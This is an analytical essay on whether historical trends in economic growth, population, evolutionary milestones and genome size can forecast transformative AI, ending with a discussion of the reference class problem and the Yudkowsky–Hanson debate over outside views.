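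AI could restore the loop if money could buy machines that do research. The machines would not have to be much smarter than people, as long as more money always bought more of them. A reader suggested that AI would help human researchers long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed but doubted that this help would be enough to restore the loop. If one AI assistant doubles a scientist's output, a second will not double it again, so the benefit stops growing however much anyone spends.

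This explanation fits the timing of the slowdown in world growth well, but its size less well. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, which has risen from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion, so technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as it did then. Instead, growth in world output per person fell from about 3 percent a year in the 1960s to 2.4 percent in the 2010s. American incomes are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because they have grown at a steady rate since 1820, even though world population growth kept accelerating until about 1960.

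Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off early, and that the easy discoveries have already been made, although a growing share of people work in research. This is plausible, but it weakens the second half of the argument, because if discoveries are getting harder for people, they will get harder for machines too.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses equations in which the level of technology, A, rises each year by an amount proportional to A^r. If r is 0, technology grows by a fixed amount each year. If r is ½, it grows with the square of time. It becomes infinite at a finite date only if r is above 1. If these values describe a fixed number of researchers, and AI then makes research effort rise in proportion to A, the exponent increases by 1.

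| r with a fixed number of researchers | Exponent once technology buys researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1½ | infinite at a finite date |
| 0 | 1 | exponential growth |
| –½ | ½ | growth with the square of time |

In this simple version, restoring the loop produces an explosion only if r is above 0. Philippon found that American productivity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. Research effort was growing during that time, so r for the United States would be below 0. An explosion could still be possible, because this version leaves out investment in buildings and machines, which strengthens the feedback. Roodman's model includes investment, and with American research data it accelerates, though very slowly.

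Several observations would count against Alexander's explanation:

- AI systems do most of the research in a field, spending on them multiplies, and the field advances no faster than before. Money would then be buying researchers without restoring the acceleration.
- Growth speeds up for decades while population stagnates and people still do the research. Something other than the number of researchers would then have been holding growth back.
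- Better historical data show that world growth had stopped accelerating well before birth rates fell.

Alexander does not expect growth to accelerate while AI only assists human researchers, so a few years of ordinary growth during that stage would not count against his view.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Alexander assumes that growth had been accelerating for a long time before the interruption in the 1960s. Garfinkel (2020) doubts this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, having found very little evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a single transition rather than the end of a long acceleration.

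The main problem is the data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), the usual source for this kind of research, offers "little more than guesses" for most countries before 1500. Even modern figures can be poor. Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15 percent.

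The evidence is also somewhat circular, because scholars estimate ancient populations partly from assumptions about what technology and land could support. If an economist then uses those estimates to show that technology and population rose together, some of the agreement comes from those assumptions.

In reply, Christiano accepted Garfinkel's complaint about the data and pointed to the figure that matters most, the population in 1 CE. The table shows how Kremer's numbers change if that figure is too low but the figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million people) and 1500 (425 million) are right.

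| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time before 1 CE | Doubling time from 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |
| 340 million (twice as many) | 1,560 years | 4,660 years |

Kremer's figure implies that growth sped up during the farming era. If the true number was 50% higher, growth slowed slightly. An error of that size is entirely possible, so we cannot tell from these figures whether farming societies grew faster as they got bigger.

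Garfinkel also looked at evidence that does not depend on such guesses. Archaeologists sometimes use the number of carbon-dated remains from a period as a rough measure of population. In several regions these counts grow in bursts, which the researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel thought this fitted separate transitions somewhat better than a smooth curve, but gave a one in three chance that the counts were almost useless for deciding between them. Christiano trusted them even less. He had fitted curves to simulated economies in which growth accelerated smoothly but with random shocks, and the results looked much the same. Two unrelated curves joined together often fit such data well even when nothing special happened at the join.

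### One curve or a few transitions

Because the ancient figures are in doubt, the debate turned to which account is more plausible to begin with. Christiano preferred a single noisy acceleration because it is simpler. Three eras of steady growth require three growth rates and two dates for the changes, and a model with that many adjustable numbers ought to fit much better than a simpler one. He also thought the three-era model fitted badly after 1500, when the data improve and growth rises over several centuries instead of jumping. He argued that if historians' figures are guesswork, their belief in separate revolutions is guesswork too.

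Garfinkel replied that hunters, farmers and industrial workers lived in very different economies, so it would be strange if one equation with fixed parameters described all three. Hunters who moved constantly could not build up much property. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. He also did not see the centuries after 1500 as a clean test, since potatoes and maize from the Americas raised Old World populations in a way that may never happen again.

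Christiano then asked why so many things should have changed together. If they changed at different times, the total would rise smoothly. Garfinkel's best answer was that one change may have set off the next. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal was available to run them. This account is reasonable, but Garfinkel admitted that such accounts are never fully satisfying.

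Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is greater than 0. The curve reaches infinity at any value above 0, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Roodman also asked critics to say how large and how regular they expect a model's errors to be, because otherwise almost any curve can be said to fit.

Garfinkel estimated from population figures up to 1700 that B lies between about –0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1, which counts against Kremer. But population rose about 145-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so the data are compatible with the growth rate having risen twelvefold in that time (if B was 0.5) or fallen by almost two thirds (if B was –0.2). Garfinkel did not show B to be 0, as Roodman points out, but he is right that nobody has shown it to be above 0 for the period before 1700.

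Roodman and Garfinkel disagree less than their exchange suggests. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and he takes seriously the possibility that the episodes are over. Garfinkel does not think separate transitions are much more likely than a noisy curve, and says of the subject that "we may in fact just be very ignorant".

### What remains without the ancient figures

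Almost any error in the data would still leave some acceleration in population growth. Suppose that our species began 300,000 years ago with a single couple and had reached four million people by 10,000 BCE. That is 21 doublings, or one about every 14,000 years. Starting with more people would make the average growth slower. On Kremer's figures, population then doubled about every 1,700 years until 1500, roughly eight times as fast. Even if forty million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, growth from then until 1500 was still more than three times as fast as before. Growth in the last two centuries was far faster than in either earlier period.

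Without the ancient figures, there is no precise account of how it happened, no good estimate of B for the whole record, and no basis for a date such as 2047.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says he thinks the old data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, but he is far from sure. If they turned out not to, he would replace Roodman's projection with one based on Hanson's growth modes, which also points to a dramatic speed-up this century. Even a mode in which the economy doubled only every two years would end within forty years if it lasted twenty doublings, which is more than any earlier mode lasted.

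This replacement is weaker than Karnofsky suggests, because it also relies on ancient figures. Hanson's doubling time for the hunting era comes from a handful of population estimates older than the ones Garfinkel rejects. Without those estimates, there is still good reason to believe that growth jumped or climbed at least twice, but not that it did so by a factor of 250. The forecast of the next jump's size depends on the size of the earlier ones.

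Two of Karnofsky's other conclusions hold up better. The first is that standard economic models predict explosive growth if machines can do all the work of research and production. Those models do not use ancient population figures, although a long record of acceleration would have made them more believable. The second is that forecasts of transformative AI should not face an especially heavy burden of proof merely because growth has been steady for two centuries, since a single past transition is enough to show that steady growth can end.

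Christiano infers about as much from the historical record. His answer to whether growth will accelerate again is "maybe, maybe not," which is still a large change of view for anyone who assumed that the future would resemble the recent past. He bases anything more definite on what is happening in technology now.

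## Whether the history of life has a trend that can be extended

Economic and population figures cover only a tiny part of the history of life. To go back further, several writers have listed life's great turning points and measured the intervals between them. If those intervals shrink according to a rule, forecasters might use it to predict when the next turning point will come.

### A curve through milestones

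Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains several graphs that plot how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. One uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis that runs from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet. At about the same time in Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov drew up his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Panov turned the gaps into rates, so that two milestones a hundred years apart give a rate of one per century.

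Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to each list. The fitted number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's, where t is the calendar year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029 for Modis's list and in 2027 for Panov's. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation.

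When x years remain until 2029, the equation puts the next milestone x/2.054 years away, so each milestone falls roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. Milestones come about once per billion years when two billion years remain, and about once per century when 200 years remain.

Korotayev treats the late 2020s as a turning point after which change slows down, rather than becoming infinitely fast, and thinks the slowdown began some decades early. His reason is that the 1960 population curve, which had the same form and almost the same end date, stopped fitting in the early 1970s. A slowdown is more believable than infinitely fast change, but the evidence for it comes from population and economic growth. Neither list of milestones shows one, and the form of the fitted curves can't represent a slowdown.

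The comparison with population is also flawed. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, note that the number of people followed a hyperbola, whereas in the lists only the rate of milestones does. The number of milestones grows far more slowly, by about three each time the remaining years shrink tenfold. Bellina and colleagues get the same curve by assuming that new things come from combining old ones, so that each milestone raises the rate by a fixed factor (1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's). They say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. When their model runs in discrete steps instead of continuously, growth is still explosive but never becomes infinite. They warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

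Even the R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds. In Modis's list, the gap after a milestone ranges from a third of the time left (from the first mammals to the first flowering plants) to three quarters of it (from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens*). Anyone using the curve to predict the next milestone could easily be wrong by half. Such errors barely lower the R² because the dates span eight powers of ten. Gaps picked at random from the same range would also give an R² above 0.99.

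The predicted date also depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, because an event a million years ago fits equally well whether the curve ends in 2029 or 2529.

### How a list can create acceleration

Suppose one notable event happened every ten years for the last 100,000 years, so change never sped up. A historian lists a third of the events from the past century but a shrinking share of older ones, because people have forgotten them or no longer think them important.

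| Years ago | Events that happened | Share the historian lists | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 9 | 1 in 3 | 3 | 30 years |
| 100–1,000 | 90 | 1 in 30 | 3 | 300 years |
| 1,000–10,000 | 900 | 1 in 300 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 10,000–100,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |

Listed events become ten times as frequent with each step towards the present, which is the pattern Korotayev found. The curve through them also approaches infinity at about the time the historian is writing. A historian who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have projected a singularity in the eleventh century.

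In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) writes that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Someone had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years.

Modis (2025) later replied, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten any. This answers the worry about forgetting fairly well. But it also means that the forecast rests on about five centuries of history, and the hundreds of thousands of years before them add almost nothing.

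The reply also leaves out how people group events. One entry in Modis's original list combines the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major animal groups) with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, a span of well over a hundred million years. Dividing that period as finely as the twentieth century would produce dozens of milestones there and much less acceleration.

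Modis acknowledges that only twelve of his fifteen original timelines were independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that another was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online. He also says that his 2025 list includes 25 entries from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. Dates can also change substantially between his lists. He put the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago in the earlier list and at 700,000 in the later one.

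Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about the choice and dating of milestones, but he began to take the lists seriously when two of them gave almost the same equation. Modis and Panov, who compiled those two lists, had no sources in common, and the origin of life is the only milestone they gave the same name and date. The agreement between their equations is the best evidence for the curve, since it makes it unlikely that one person's odd choices produced it. But Modis and Panov could still have had the same habit in choosing milestones, and any historian who followed the rule in the table would find the same kind of curve. The numerator is close to 2 in both equations mainly because the lists are of similar length. Spreading twice as many milestones over the same period in the same way would raise it to about 3.5.

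The forecasts have also been hard to test. Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. He therefore credits a milestone with more change only because the next one came sooner. He fitted two curves to these values. If change grew exponentially from one milestone to the next, new milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinitely many by about 2023. If change was near its peak and about to decline, the next was due in 2033.

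Modis reported in an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the three early milestones had appeared, which favoured the slower curve. He has since counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the slower curve predicted. He now expects the next milestone in 2050 to 2052. Someone who preferred the faster curve could have counted the smartphone in 2007 and deep learning in 2012. Whether a forecast came true therefore depends on what the forecaster chooses to count as a milestone.

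Yudkowsky's argument from new design processes avoids this problem because it requires only that a few major breaks occurred, even if their timing followed no pattern.

### The largest living things

Body size can be measured in standard units, unlike importance. In *Two-Phase Increase In The Maximum Size Of Life Over 3.5 Billion Years*, Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009) traced the volume of the largest known organism through the fossil record. That maximum volume grew by about 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), mostly in two jumps of about six orders each. BioNumbers' *Dates of pronounced jump (~6 orders of magnitude) in maximum size*, a database entry drawn from the study, dates the first jump to about 1.9 billion years ago and the second to between 600 and 450 million years ago. The first came with cells that have a nucleus, and the second with many-celled bodies.

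Averaged over the whole record, maximum size doubled about every 66 million years, but it never grew at that rate for long. A forecaster 450 million years ago who extended the jump that had just ended would have expected another 18 orders of magnitude by now. The actual increase for animals was 1.5, according to a figure quoted on a University of Waikato biology blog. Extending the average rate over the much longer record up to then would have predicted about two, which is close. But for the 1.3 billion years between the jumps, the same method would have predicted about six orders of magnitude, far more than occurred. A long window therefore helps only if the forecaster is lucky about when the next jump comes.

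Both jumps came with or slightly after rises in atmospheric oxygen. According to *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, oxygen allowed new forms of life but did not force them to appear, and they often appeared only after a long delay. The variety of plant forms also rose in bursts as plants evolved new ways to grow and reproduce, according to *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*. These records support the idea that innovation can break a trend, but they do not show the breaks coming closer together. Hanson's doubling time for the largest animal brain is an average over 550 million years, so it could hide similar jumps.

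The record for the largest organism can also rise when most organisms are not getting larger. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began close to the simplest possible form, so it had room to spread in only one direction. For example, suppose sixteen lineages all start at the smallest possible size. In each round, half the lineages at each size grow by one step and the other half shrink by one, except that those already at the smallest size stay there instead of shrinking. After four rounds, the largest lineage is four steps up, although no lineage ever had more than an even chance of growing. Six of the sixteen are at the smallest size, more than at any other.

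The biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes passive trends, in which lineages start near a lower limit and spread out with no overall tendency to increase, from driven trends, in which most lineages tend to increase. One test is whether the minimum rises too, which would suggest a driven trend. Bacteria are still tiny and still vastly outnumber animals, which suggests that much of the rise in maximum size and complexity was passive. A passive trend also slows down. With a fixed number of lineages, the maximum takes about four times as long to get twice as far from its starting value.

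*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* presents evidence against a purely undirected history. Unrelated lineages have often evolved similar bodies, which suggests that physics and chemistry steer evolution towards some forms. That may make the forms more predictable, but it doesn't show how fast they appear. To extend the rise in complexity, a forecaster needs evidence that the push towards complexity gets stronger over time, and the size or complexity of the most extreme organism isn't enough to show that.

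### Life before the Earth

Genomes appear to offer a better measure, because DNA has carried life's instructions for billions of years. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) counted the functional DNA in major groups of organisms, leaving out repeated sequences. When plotted on a logarithmic scale against the date each group appeared, the amounts lie close to a straight line, with a doubling about every 376 million years.

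Sharov and Gordon then extended the line back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of genetic information. The line reaches that point 9.7 billion years ago, plus or minus 2.5 billion years, which is before the Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago.

The extra time comes from the growth from one base pair to the roughly half a million in the simplest bacteria. That growth takes 19 doublings, or about seven billion years at 376 million years each, but there were bacteria on Earth by about 3.5 billion years ago. Sharov and Gordon accepted the trend line and concluded that life began elsewhere and later reached the Earth.

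Other scientists had suggested that evolution might have been faster at the start because the first organisms had no competitors. Sharov and Gordon replied that early life also lacked accurate copying and a working metabolism, so it should have evolved more slowly. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't use their trend line to choose between them because it contains no data from before bacteria. Sharov and Gordon's figures also suggest that the rate depends on the organism. They estimate a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of simple cells, both much longer than for organisms with a cell nucleus.

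*Life After Earth* (Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever, 2013) also identifies a statistical problem. Nobody knows exactly when these groups appeared, and errors in the dates make a fitted line too flat. A flatter line reaches one base pair at an earlier date, which makes life look older. With a typical dating error of 500 million years, the true slope would be about 14 percent steeper than the fitted one. That correction alone lowers the central estimate to about 8.5 billion years. But once Marzban and colleagues include the uncertainty of predicting so far outside the data, the range includes 4.5 billion years.

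The data therefore neither show that life is older than the Earth nor give a useful date for its origin. The straight line may describe the growth of genomes since bacteria quite well. But it was a mistake to extend it into a period when a different process may have operated, and then to trust the result over the simpler explanation that the rate had changed.

### Why a lucky history can look regular

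A selection effect also distorts every record of life on Earth, because nobody could study the history of a planet where intelligent life never appeared.

In 1983 Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) sets out his reasoning. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should have appeared when the Sun was much younger. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because biology has little to do with the physics of stars. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so that it appears only on a few lucky planets, and usually late in their stars' lives.

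Carter explained the difficulty by supposing that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose there are k of them, which must happen in order, and each has a small constant chance per million years. The chance of completing one step within a time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance of completing all k is

P(t) ∝ t^k.

Now consider only the planets that complete every step before they stop being habitable at time T. The share of them that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)^k. The average finishing time is therefore

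∫₀ᵀ t · (k·t^(k−1)/T^k) dt = kT/(k+1).

With six steps, the last falls on average at 6T/7, or six-sevenths of the way through the habitable period. The steps are like six points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it into seven equal parts.

| Hard steps | Average finishing time, as a share of the habitable period | Chance of finishing in the first three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
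| 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 32% |
| 6 | 86% | 18% |
| 10 | 91% | 6% |

Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps, because the Sun seemed to have half its life left. Later models suggest that the Earth will become too hot, or too short of carbon dioxide for plants, in roughly one to two billion years. That means humans appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits a larger number of steps. This timing is compatible with six steps, but also with three or four.

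On the lucky planets where every step happens in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if one is a thousand times harder than another, provided all are hard. A step that would normally take a trillion years must have happened there within the same few billion years as the others. An even pace in the fossil record is therefore poor evidence that evolution makes steady progress, and we can't tell from the record which step was hardest.

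On Carter's model, the spacing of past major steps in the history of life is not a base rate for the next one. These steps have come roughly every 800 million years on Earth, but the model implies that the typical wait for each could be a hundred billion years, and that we see them close together only because we would not be here otherwise. Our existence does not depend on when the next step comes, so if natural selection had to produce it, the trend would probably stop with us.

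The same reasoning applies to the origin of life. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses Bayes's theorem to state Carter's argument that observers are certain to find life on their own planet whether life starts easily or almost never, so finding it is not evidence for either. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a reply by Whitmire, who holds that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew it existed. By that standard, its existence favours the view that life starts easily. More fossils would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how to reason from one's own existence.

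### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the steps was hard in Carter's sense. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these steps average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which fits Carter's model well. Researchers usually call the steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

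Mills and colleagues give several other ways in which something could appear to have happened only once:

- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, which biologists long thought was a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier we would probably never have heard of them.
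- The first lineage to succeed may occupy the available space and leave no opening for a second.
- A successful step may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and later filled the air with it.

One explanation for why humans appeared late is that animals could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, which took billions of years to build up. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) argued that most major evolutionary innovations come fairly readily once life exists.

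This account fits the jumps in body size better than Carter's model does, since luck alone would not explain why they followed rises in oxygen. But Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and they still have to explain why the environment took so much of the Earth's habitable period to become suitable. If Carter is right, luck set the pace of evolution, and if Mills and colleagues are right, the slow chemistry of the air and oceans did. Neither controls how fast engineers can build intelligent machines, so choosing between the two accounts is of limited help in forecasting.

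### What evolution's success says about building intelligence

The history of life might still show that intelligence can be built. Natural selection produced it without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do the same. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their main concern was Carter's selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution succeeded there, and may wrongly conclude that intelligence is easy to produce.

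Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less distorted by this effect, such as intelligence in animals outside our line of descent. Our existence requires that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses or crows did. Mills and colleagues note that octopuses use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm. Evolution apparently produced a good deal of intelligence more than once, starting from very simple nervous systems. This can't show that going from there to human intelligence was easy, because no other living species has done it.

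The timing of hard steps gives some evidence about that distance. On Carter's model, they should be spread over the whole history of life. If there were six and the last has just finished, the chance that any of the other five fell within the past 20 million years is about 2 percent. The path from early apes to humans therefore probably contains at most one hard step. Most hard steps, if there were any, came much earlier, in the origin of life and of complex cells, and engineers don't have to repeat those.

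Shulman and Bostrom concluded that these considerations answer the selection objection partly or completely, depending on how one should reason from one's own existence. Another difficulty is that evolution tested enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, a search too large for engineers to copy directly. They would need shortcuts, and evolution's success doesn't show how easy those are to find. So even at its strongest, the argument supports the view that people can build intelligent machines but doesn't indicate how long it should take.

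## How to judge whether a reference class fits

A forecaster can compare transformative AI with electricity, farming, the first human minds or failed prophecies, and each comparison gives a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it is much older than AI.

### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, but his doctor can't determine from them whether to send him there.

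In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had lived in Madeira, if there were enough of them. Each extra detail makes the remaining cases more like Smith but leaves fewer of them, and matching every detail would leave only Smith.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, such as a forecaster who calls it "just my own estimate", still has to decide which facts about a case should shape that belief. A theory that lets people believe whatever they like avoids the problem, but it also gives them no guidance.

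The law professor Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, treats the choice of class as a case of statistical model selection. A curve that passes through every data point copies random noise, while a straight line may miss a real bend. Similarly, chance has too much influence on the average of a narrow class, and a broad class mixes cases that differ in important ways. The typical error of a forecast based on a class average is

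√(b² + s²/n),

where n is the number of cases, s is how much they vary, and b is how far the class's true average lies from the right answer for the new case. The table uses invented figures for valuing a house.

| Class | Sales (n) | Variation (s) | Bias (b) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same street and size | 4 | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Same suburb and size | 36 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
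| Whole city | 400 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |

The middle reference class does best here. Cheng's method only picks the better of two proposed classes, which is enough for a court with two opposing sides. He doesn't claim that statistics can find the best possible class. The method also needs data on how well each class predicts, and nobody has that data for transformative AI.

The mathematician James Franklin (2010) replied in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* that the right class consists of the cases that share every relevant feature with the new one. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome. For example, the number of bathrooms is relevant to a house's price if houses with more bathrooms tend to sell for more.

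Checking for such a correlation requires cases both with and without the outcome. Hanson's list of growth modes contains only changes that came with much faster growth. He suggests that these changes made useful discoveries easier to spread, but writing and printing did that too, and neither appears as a jump in his series. Hanson could answer that writing and printing helped prepare for later jumps. Even so, a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will cause a jump should look at every innovation that might have caused one.

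Franklin also admits that part of the problem is unsolved. Suppose 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has figures on Texan philosophers. There is no accepted way to work out how likely Jones, a Texan philosopher, is to be a millionaire. Forecasting AI poses much the same problem, since AI is both a product that companies buy and possibly a new kind of designer.

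### Where outside views have worked

The evidence for outside views comes mostly from people planning their own work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, they expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5, even excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent met their own best estimate. When they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they still guessed 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by then.

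In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. But when Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while forecasting, 71 percent of their remarks were about plans and only 7 percent were about past experience. In another experiment, students who had to connect their past experience with the forecast were not too optimistic on average.

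However, the students' own forecasts were informative. Those who expected to finish their theses early usually did finish before the others, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Outsiders who predicted when someone else would finish paid more attention to that person's past record, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

Cost estimates for large projects are similarly optimistic. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the inflation-adjusted final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate when the decision to build was made. The table shows seven of their 23 project types.

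| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

An average over all projects would mislead the builders of both a solar farm and an Olympic stadium. Averages can mislead even within a class. Fewer than a fifth of the computing projects went more than 50 percent over budget, so a small number of very large overruns must account for much of the 73 percent average overrun. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner says that just under half of projects come in on budget, and about 8.5 percent come in both on budget and on time.

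These figures show that planners are too optimistic, but they don't prove that a reference class would do better. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that reference class forecasting has proved more accurate than conventional methods. The forecaster finds similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. The American Planning Association recommends the method even for one-off projects such as museums and stadiums.

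Planners often object that their project is unique, as forecasters for a railway called the A-Train did. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) reasonably replies that railways differ in their routes and designs but still tend to cost more and attract fewer passengers than planned, which is enough for a prediction. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. The claim that AI is unlike anything before it therefore warrants some suspicion.

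Still, an unprecedented event is very different from these cases. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) uses a reference class of 1,073 firms for Amazon's sales growth. Only about one in five grew as fast as the most optimistic expert expected Amazon to grow. Nobody can make a comparable check on the next growth mode, because Hanson has only three earlier speed-ups to compare it with.

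There are no fleets of fusion plants to study, so forecasters combine records from nuclear fission, space missions, large scientific facilities and major transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). This is reasonable because fusion plants will also have contractors, budgets and new engineering. It is less clear what a transformation of the whole economy has in common with any of these projects.

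The evidence also concerns a particular mistake, which is being too optimistic about one's own plans. Students and builders picture their plans going well, and builders may also want to get theirs approved. AI forecasters include people who hope for the technology, fear it or sell it, so their biases may push in different directions. A correction that works for optimistic planners therefore doesn't tell us which way to adjust an AI forecast.

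### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in 2005, while discussing a well-known story about a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The team, which included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, if they finished at all, and this team took eight.

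Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that the outside view worked in that case because the class was obvious. He wanted data that were close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of the same die. He thought nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to provide an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. For example, one could collect predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented, and count how many came true and how long they took.

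Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposed this class already had a good idea what the count would show. He asked why Hanson didn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of such cases, so the person counting would have to decide what belonged and would probably remember the cases that suited the argument.

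In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky compared predicting when a student will finish an assignment to drawing another ball "from the same barrel" after many similar draws. The earlier draws show what is in the barrel, and much the same causes are at work each time. He thought that reasoning from animal brains, hunting, farming and industry to self-improving AI was very different, and that experiments on homework provide no evidence for it.

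Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. Taw puts AI with failed prophecies, and Hanson puts it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would put AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged in the class that gave the right answer.

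Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the argument, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum. Outside views rely on visible features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on deeper concepts and longer chains of reasoning. Hanson thought the important question was how well tested the concepts were.

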